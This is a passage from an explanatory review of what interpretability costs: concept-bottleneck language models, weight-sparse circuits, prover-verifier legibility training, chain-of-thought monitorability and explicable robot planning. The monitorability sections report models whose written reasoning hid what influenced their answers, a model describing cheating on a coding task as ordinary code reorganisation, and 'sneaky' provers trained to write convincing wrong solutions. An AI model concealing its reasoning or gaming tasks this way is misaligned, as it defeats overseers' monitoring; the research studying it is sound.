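*kᵢ* × (*Kᵢ* · *W*ᵧ).

Suppose the model detects "state elections" with a strength of 0.9, and multiplying this concept's numbers by the weights for "ballot" gives 2.0. The concept then adds 1.8 to the score of "ballot". If the other known concepts add 0.2, the discovered concepts 2.5 and the residual 0.5, the score is 5.0. Removing "state elections" lowers the score to 3.2, which makes "ballot" about six times less likely relative to any token whose score stays the same. The final version of the model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position, so a person has to check at most 160 contributions and the residual.

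The scores would add up exactly however the hidden state was split into lists of numbers and a residual, because the parts always sum to the original hidden state. The last step therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the module. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts' names describe them accurately.

Guide Labs adds three penalties to the usual loss for predicting tokens. The first applies when the model fails to detect the labelled concepts, the second when the discovered concepts fail to account for what the labelled ones leave out, and the third when the two groups carry overlapping information. Guide Labs also deletes parts of the residual at random during training so that the model learns not to depend on it. For much of training, it sometimes replaces the detected concepts with the true labels, which limits the leakage that affects concept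 bottlenecks.

Removing the residual completely lowered accuracy too much. When Guide Labs tried this in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would get 25%. Steerling-8B therefore keeps this unnamed side channel, as the hybrid models of bird photographs do.

### How much do the named concepts explain?

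Guide Labs measures how much of a score comes from the concept module as

(|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|),

where each term is the size of that part's contribution, ignoring its sign. The average was 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after further training to follow instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, gave a figure of over 84% and added that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

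These percentages combine the known and discovered concepts, and only the known ones had names before training. For example, if the known concepts contribute 4, the discovered ones 3 and the residual 1, the concept module's share is 87.5% and the known concepts' share is 50%. If the contributions are 0.5, 6.5 and 1, the module's share is the same, but the known concepts' share is about 6%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives only the combined figure, so readers can't tell how much of a typical prediction passes through concepts that people defined. Researchers could study and name the discovered concepts after training, but those names would be post-hoc explanations.

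Known and discovered concepts also overlap more after the model is trained to follow instructions. The overlap measure, for which lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during this training, even though the objective still penalised overlap.

A concept can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" to keep the model off that subject, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept had been lowering them. The company now subtracts a concept's contribution only from tokens whose scores the concept raises.

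Steering, or adding a concept to make the model write about it, worked poorly at first. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never switched on, however strongly Guide Labs added them. The company then trained the model to respond to steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the quality of the text rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Steering made the concept more prominent than naming it in the prompt did, but the text was much worse. Prompting the earlier version had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality.

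The largest gap in the explanation comes before the concept module, whose detectors work from a hidden state calculated by 32 layers of an ordinary, opaque network. A person can see that "state elections" raised the score of "ballot", but not how the network worked out that the passage was about an election. If the model names the wrong winner, the concepts may well show only that it was writing about elections. The paper states that it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

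Steerling-8B also estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. In addition, it finds similar passages in the training data. The release announcement described these passages as the data that "drove the output", but the technical paper claims only that they are similar.

### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

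To measure the effect of the concept module, Guide Labs compared four families of models. Two were autoregressive models, which write one token after another. The other two were diffusion models, which fill in a block of blank tokens in any order. Only one family of each type had the module. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model with the module.

For each family, the researchers chose four compute budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. Within each budget they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller models more text, and fitted a curve to find the lowest loss that the budget could buy. They then fitted the formula

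lowest loss = *a* × *C*^α,

where *C* is the compute and *a* is a constant. The more negative the exponent α, the faster the loss falls as compute grows. A separate fit estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The brackets give 90% intervals.

| Family | Exponent α | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
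| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Guide Labs concludes that interpretability adds a small amount to a model's loss, and that this amount does not grow with scale. Its June 2026 summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says that models with and without concepts have the "same slope and a small constant gap". The exponents don't support this. In both the autoregressive and the diffusion pair, the intervals for the exponent α do not overlap, and the model with concepts improves faster. If these slopes continued, every tenfold increase in compute would lower the concept models' loss by about 2% more than the plain models' in the autoregressive pair and about 4% more in the diffusion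 pair, and the concept models would eventually have the lower loss.

The paper gives a good reason not to expect this. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest models but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage that fades as models grow, which makes their loss fall unusually fast. Once the disadvantage is gone, the remaining gap between models with and without concepts could stay constant, shrink or grow. The estimates of the remaining loss are too uncertain to show which will happen. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval runs from almost zero to 2.47 and overlaps the interval for those without.

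The comparison also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract suggests. The plain models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and the concept models between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap only over a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs. Including it extends the range for concept models to nearly four orders of magnitude, but the study has no plain model of the same size trained on the same data, so the concept module's effect on performance at eight billion parameters is unknown.

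The study gives better evidence that developers can predict how a concept model will perform. A curve that was fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, and that allowed for some loss at any scale, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than predicted. The simpler formula, which assumed that loss could fall to zero, predicted 2.25. Its larger error suggests that loss falls less steeply as models grow.

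Guide Labs also found that its measures of interpretability improved with compute. Larger models detected the labelled concepts better, routed more of each score through the concept module, and had concepts that matched their names more closely. Their known and discovered concepts also overlapped less, but the forecasts of this overlap for Steerling-8B were poor. The actual value was 1.55, while one formula predicted 2.16 and another, which fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62.

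### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size from Meta, Google, DeepSeek and other developers. The table shows the average score on all seven benchmarks and the average without the two mathematics tests.

| Model | Training compute | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
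| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 times | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 times | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 times | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 times | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 times | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 times | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The other models average 57.8 on all seven tests, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of the two mathematics tests, and it comes last without them. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, scored ten points higher overall than Steerling-8B with about twice the compute.

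Steerling-8B fell further behind after it was trained to follow instructions. It averaged 33.6 on a different set of six tests, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA and 51.7 for OLMo 2. It still beat LLaMA2, which scored 27.9.

The concept module may account for little of this gap. The other models had more compute and different training data, and Guide Labs describes mistakes in its training run that were unrelated to concepts. The program hid too many tokens late in the run, which hurt performance on tests of knowledge, and the data contained little mathematics or code. A second, much shorter run with better data raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14% to 44%. The benchmarks show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not that adding the module has little effect on accuracy.

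All of this evidence comes from Guide Labs, the company that built the model. It has released the weights, so other researchers can check how much the known concepts contribute. Measuring the module's effect on performance would be harder, because someone would have to train a second model without it.

### Removing most of the connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inside of a network readable. They worked with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others. Researchers suspect that such networks represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units, which they call superposition. One unit may then respond to several unrelated things. Giving each unit only a few connections makes it harder for the network to spread concepts this way.

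The models learned to predict the next token in Python code. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The program adjusts all the weights to improve the predictions, as in ordinary training.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. Every table keeps the same fraction.
3. The fraction starts at 100% and shrinks gradually over the course of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

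A weight that the program has set to zero can become nonzero again if later adjustments make it large enough. The limit on the number of weights is an interpretability constraint, not a penalty.

To find out whether these models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the opening mark. In another, it has to follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

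For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual units, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. The search algorithm tries to switch off as many nodes as possible, freezing each at its average value, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

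Circuits in a sparse model, which limits the number of nonzero weights, were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, which has no such limit. The two models had equal loss on ordinary code.

### Circuits that a person can follow

A person can check every step of the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit in the first layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

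The circuit for closing lists is an example of how this kind of reading can reveal errors. In Python, a simple list such as `[1, 2` ends with one bracket, and a nested list such as `[[1, 2` ends with two. The model has a detector for opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, a second attention head makes the model close the list with two brackets.

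An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would make it close the list with two brackets instead of one. Both predictions were right, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

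This is the clearest case in either project of people finding a fault by reading a language model's workings. But it took considerable effort, and the researchers chose their examples because they looked simple. They studied three circuits in detail but understood only the outline of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

Finding a circuit also depends on having a task to start from. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, so a researcher might be able to discover it just by following them. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, and some minor parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

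### The price of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software and training methods could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many parameters as that.

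Even in the small models, some concepts remained spread over several units that also did other work. Other units carried information in how active they were, so describing when they switched on was not enough to explain them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a first test, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with connections called bridges that translate between the two at every layer. They then changed the value of the unit in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and passed the change across a bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

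Used this way, a sparse model is a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection applies again that an imitation may work for different reasons from the original. The bridges provide some protection, because the two models are trained to match at every layer, not just in their answers.

### Can people understand individual weights?

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for weights whose role they could describe across all the text a model normally processes. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark, if the next token is a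 word".

A good rule has to cover the places where the weight matters and leave out those where it doesn't. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies brings the loss to 0.001 above normal, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply brings the loss to 0.008 above normal, that recovers 20%. These are separate measurements, so the percentages need not add up to 100%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of the text.

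The researchers tested the sparse OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
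| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, with about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passing the strictest test in the sparse models. The results also show that a language model can easily produce a convincing but wrong description. In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights seemed to have a good rule, but almost none of the rules held up reliably on new text.

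About 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model still failed the strictest test. Some of them hardly affect the predictions, so this does not mean that 85% of the model's behaviour is unexplained. But a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does in those cases or how it works with others. Someone studying the model one weight at a time would still have to work out how the weights combine.

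### What each design lets a person check

The two designs help with different kinds of checking. Suppose Steerling-8B closed a nested list with too few brackets because it was averaging when it should have been counting. A user might see that a concept related to programming had raised the score of the wrong token, but the list of concepts would not show the averaging. In a sparse model, a researcher could find the faulty method and predict which lists the model would get wrong.

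Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant's ethnicity influenced an assessment written by a language model. No sparse model is capable enough to write such an assessment, but Steerling-8B could, and its list of labels includes 38 for references to demographic groups. If one of these labels had contributed strongly to the wording, the bank would have a reason to investigate.

Even if none of them had, the bank could not conclude that ethnicity played no part, because information about it might have reached the output through a discovered concept, the residual, or a known concept whose name does not suggest ethnicity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculated contribution of that concept to each score would be exact, but its name would be misleading. The opaque layers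 could also have used ethnicity to decide which other concepts to activate.

Both projects also leave open how well people outside the development team could do this checking. Guide Labs' annotators judged names for lists of words and never had to find a mistake in the model's output. At OpenAI, the researchers who had trained the models read the circuits themselves.

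## What does it cost to make a language model's written reasoning readable?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without tracing circuits or studying a list of concepts. The text is also part of the computation, because each new token depends on the ones before it. But the network that produces the tokens is still opaque, so a model that reasons in words isn't interpretable by design.

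A reader can check each step of a maths solution however the model found it, but to learn why a model recommended a drug, they need text that reflects what influenced the recommendation. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways readable reasoning can fail to reflect what influenced the answer. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra tokens for its internal calculation, even though the words don't describe that calculation. Or its choice and order of words may carry information that a reader wouldn't notice.

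### Training a model against a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

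To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. The verifier has about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover's prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

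Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program trains a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. It trains a new prover, in both roles, against that verifier.
3. It adds the new prover's solutions to the examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

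OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the wrong solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly set up 5 × 9 but gave the result as 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

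The exact reward matters for accuracy. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the program subtracts their average verifier score from each score. Suppose four solutions in the helpful role end up with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the second is wrong. The first solution earns 3. The second earns −1 because it was convincing but wrong. The other two are correct but also earn −1, because every solution with a below-average score gets that penalty. The reward therefore does little to preserve methods that give right answers but are hard for the verifier to follow.

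Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, but it never matched the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the method achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

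To test whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on those from less heavily trained models. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions just as well as the original model's, though the helpful prover solved more problems. The original model was therefore not on the performance-interpretability frontier.

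The experiment measured quick checking, and people with more time might have done better on the harder texts. It also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because a model had produced only right or only wrong solutions to them.

Training in the sneaky role may also produce mistakes that people find harder to spot. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors given a minute per solution did worse on sneaky solutions from later rounds. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result.

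The method also depends on the difference in size between the two models. Training was unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one kind of problem.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

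Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the tax, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these jobs. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and it loses reward if it changes the final answer. They compared the results on 1,024 maths problems:

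| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the rewriting barely affected accuracy. But a second model had to write a second text for every answer, which takes more computing.

The 22.3% figure probably exaggerates how much accuracy the ordinary method loses. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover's low accuracy may be largely because it had to write its checkable solution without working out the answer first. They didn't test the translations on people, although they noticed that the texts became shorter and better structured.

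A translation is a post-hoc explanation, but Rudin's objection to such explanations matters less for mathematics because a reader can check a proof without knowing whether the solver used it. If a model recommended rejecting a loan, however, a clear and valid argument for rejection might leave out what influenced the model.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

Developers also need to know how readable a model's reasoning is without special training. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed two scores, which a language model assigns by following written instructions. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

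| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or not in the user's language | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Only small pieces make sense | Just a few relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with a few difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | All of the necessary steps |

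Legibility and coverage are scored separately. A complete proof in a language the user can't read scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a confused but readable text that never gets near the answer could get the reverse.

Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to difficult problems. A model may not need written reasoning to solve an easy problem, so the text could be a justification added afterwards. A wrong answer may come with muddled text just because the problem was too hard for the model. If a model solves a problem that it couldn't solve without writing, the necessary reasoning should be in the text, and the scores measure whether a person could find and follow it.

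The researchers tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Their average scores ranged from 97% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and from 95% to 99.4% for coverage. But the lapses in coverage could be serious. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations it needed, and GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave an answer that never appeared in its reasoning.

To check the scoring, Emmons and colleagues damaged good texts. Legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less when the researchers encoded a text or rewrote it in an invented language, and coverage scores fell when they removed steps. This shows that the scores can detect obvious damage, but not that a text reflects what produced the answer, which Emmons and colleagues treat as a separate question. For example, a model could copy an answer from a hint and then write a perfect derivation of it.

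### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning easier to monitor?

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, usually another language model, can tell from the written reasoning what a model is doing. In a common test, researchers add a hint to some questions and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. They score the result as

share of influenced answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared.

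If the monitor detects 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0, and one that flags a random half of them scores about 0.25.

Earlier studies found that monitorability often rises early in reinforcement learning, even though nothing rewards it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, February 2026) tested how general this is by training two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows the average change in the monitorability score. The last column compares later scores with the best score from the first 300 steps.

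| Training data | First 300 steps | Steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability was only weakly and inconsistently related to capability. In the smaller model, monitorability tended to rise with capability on maths but often fell on other subjects. In the larger model, it fell on maths and rose on code. Developers therefore can't expect a more capable model to be easier to monitor, but they don't always have to give up capability to improve monitorability.

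Training the smaller model only to follow instructions made it easier to monitor but considerably less capable. The researchers also tried training models for 600 steps on the other subjects, then 600 steps on following instructions. The best monitorability score was 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger one, compared with 0.42 and 0.54 without instruction training.

Harder training problems helped less. The smaller model scored 0.39 after training on easy maths problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for the rewards to have much effect.

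A higher monitorability score may not mean that a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning. As scores rose, the models' answers tended to draw more on the question and less on the reasoning, judging by the weight the networks gave to each part of the text. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", so they also changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores in the larger model, but the agreement varied more in the smaller one.

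Rewards can also reduce monitorability: as Davies and Bearman note, penalising unwanted thoughts can make the written reasoning less informative.

### Paying for longer reasoning

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests and found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. Longer reasoning also takes more computing, because the network has to run again for each token. The developer therefore accepts a monitorability tax in the form of more computing rather than lower accuracy.

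A developer could get more written reasoning to inspect by replacing a large model that writes little with a smaller one that reasons at length, provided that the smaller one can solve the same problems. As an invented example, suppose the large model uses 4 units of computing per 1,000 tokens and needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, while the smaller model uses 1 unit per 1,000 tokens and needs 8,000. The smaller model would use 8 units instead of 4 to reach the same answer, and would produce eight times as much reasoning to inspect. The actual difference in computing would depend on the models and the task.

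Xiong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. When they raised the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly more capable. But they varied the limit used in training, while OpenAI compared texts of different lengths from models it had already trained. A higher limit in training may encourage rambling, even if a trained model reveals more when it reasons for longer.

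Extra length may also help a monitor more than a person. A language model can read thousands of tokens quickly, but a contractor with 45 seconds needs a short solution.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decrease came from shorter and less informative reasoning, and Astra sometimes wrote almost none. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of equal length, most of the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared. Astra could also complete many more tasks without any written reasoning, so more capable models may depend less on it.

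Length did not explain everything. In one test, health questions included a patient's opinion. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning read as if it had reached them independently. A monitor that saw only the final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, because Astra's answers mentioned the opinion more often. In another test, Astra often described a way of cheating on a coding task as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a rule. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

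OpenAI released Astra despite these results, because other tests showed that it respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol.

Davies and Bearman report that other developers had similar concerns. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models.

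Davies and Bearman audited these three companies and found that all of them fully disclosed how much a monitor gains from seeing the written reasoning. The companies only partly disclosed how legible the reasoning is and whether it reflects the model's actual computation. Google DeepMind reports legibility on the scale from 0 to 4, but the companies define and test legibility differently, so readers can't use the results to tell whose models are easiest to follow. Most of the results also come from private tests that outside researchers would find hard to repeat.

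## How much plan quality is lost when a planner does what people expect?

Someone who works beside a robot can't read its planning model, but they can compare what it does with what they expected. A planner can make the robot easier to follow by choosing the plan the person expects. But if the person is wrong about the task, that plan may be slow, expensive or even dangerous.

### Two models of one task

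Researchers describe this situation with two planning models. Let *R* be the planner's own model and *H* the observer's idea of it, including what the observer believes about the operators, their costs, the starting state and the goal. A plan π then has two costs, *C*(π, *R*) and *C*(π, *H*). Let *C*\*(*R*) and *C*\*(*H*) be the costs of the cheapest plan in each model. A plan is explicable if it reaches the goal in *R* and

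*C*(π, *H*) ≈ *C*\*(*H*),

so the observer could hardly think of a better one. The loss in plan quality is *C*(π, *R*) − *C*\*(*R*). It can't be negative, for the same reason that restricting a class of models can't lower its best error. It may be zero even if the two models differ, for example if they disagree only about a corridor that no good plan uses.

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explicable behaviour from two related kinds that people often confuse with it. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses those two kinds as probabilities.

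| Behaviour | What the observer can tell | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | This is a sensible way to reach the known goal | Closeness to an expected plan |
| Legible | Which of several goals the agent has | Probability of the true goal, given the actions so far |
| Predictable | What the agent will do next | Probability of the rest of the plan, given the actions so far |

Suppose a robot can move only north or east, and its goal is three squares east and one square north. It has four shortest routes, all of them explicable. If it goes north first, only one route remains, so the observer can predict every later move. If it goes east first, three routes remain. Going north first is also more legible if the observer thinks the goal might be three squares due east, because a robot that can't go south could no longer reach that square. The robot therefore becomes more legible and predictable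 without taking a longer route.

The three properties can also conflict. If a robot begins with a strange detour that leaves only one way to finish, the rest of its plan is predictable, but the plan as a whole is not explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues cite experiments in which legibility mattered more than predictability when people worked with a robot.

### Correcting the observer

The planner can also keep its optimal plan and correct the observer's model, which researchers call model reconciliation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over if it moves with its arm out. To carry a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. An observer who doesn't know about the danger would expect the robot to skip the tucking. If the robot tells the observer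 that it must tuck in its arm before moving, its plan becomes optimal in the observer's corrected model.

This explanation doesn't mention that the robot must also lower its torso before moving, or that tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation minimally complete if it is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal for the observer. Later corrections can undermine such an explanation. If the observer then learned that the torso must be low, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan would seem to be missing a step. A monotonic explanation avoids this by including enough facts that the plan stays optimal whatever else the observer learns about the robot's model.

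### The MEGA objective

A planner doesn't have to choose between following expectations completely and explaining everything. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, introduced an algorithm called MEGA, which looks for the plan π and the set of corrections *E* that minimise

|*E*| + α × (*C*(π, *R*) − *C*\*(*R*)).

Here |*E*| is the number of corrections, and α (alpha) is the number of corrections the planner would make to save one unit of plan cost. The plan must work in *R* and be optimal in the observer's model after the corrections. As α increases, the planner moves from plans the observer expects, which need little explanation, to lower-cost plans that need more.

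MEGA searches over models of the task:

1. It starts with the observer's model and no corrections.
2. It creates new models by changing one fact at a time to agree with *R*, such as a precondition, a cost or part of the starting state. It examines models with fewer corrections first.
3. For each model, it finds the cheapest plan and calculates the objective. A plan that fails in *R* counts as infinitely expensive.
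4. It stops when it reaches a model whose cheapest plan is also the cheapest in *R*, and returns the plan and corrections with the lowest total so far.

The search can stop there because every remaining model needs at least as many corrections and no plan's extra cost can be below zero. It considers only changes that agree with the planner's model, so MEGA's explanations may leave facts out but never contradict that model. If the planner's model is wrong, the observer will learn the same mistake.

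### The rover and the Martian

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade lets a Mars rover carry all its samples at once. A Martian who has been spying on it knows only an older, very cautious version and believes the rover must send soil and rock data from a place before taking a photograph there. To meet this expectation, the rover would have to collect soil, send the soil data, drop the sample, collect rock, send the rock data and then take the photograph. By its own model, it could take the photograph immediately.

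To see how the search works, suppose every action costs 1 and the Martian's model lists the soil data and rock data as separate preconditions. The last three columns give the MEGA total for different values of α.

| What the rover explains | Actions | Extra cost | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | **1.0** | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Photographs don't need rock data | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | **1.8** | 3.0 |
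| Photographs don't need rock or soil data | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

The search would also try explaining only that photographs don't need soil data. This saves less, because the Martian believes the rover must also collect soil whenever it collects rock.

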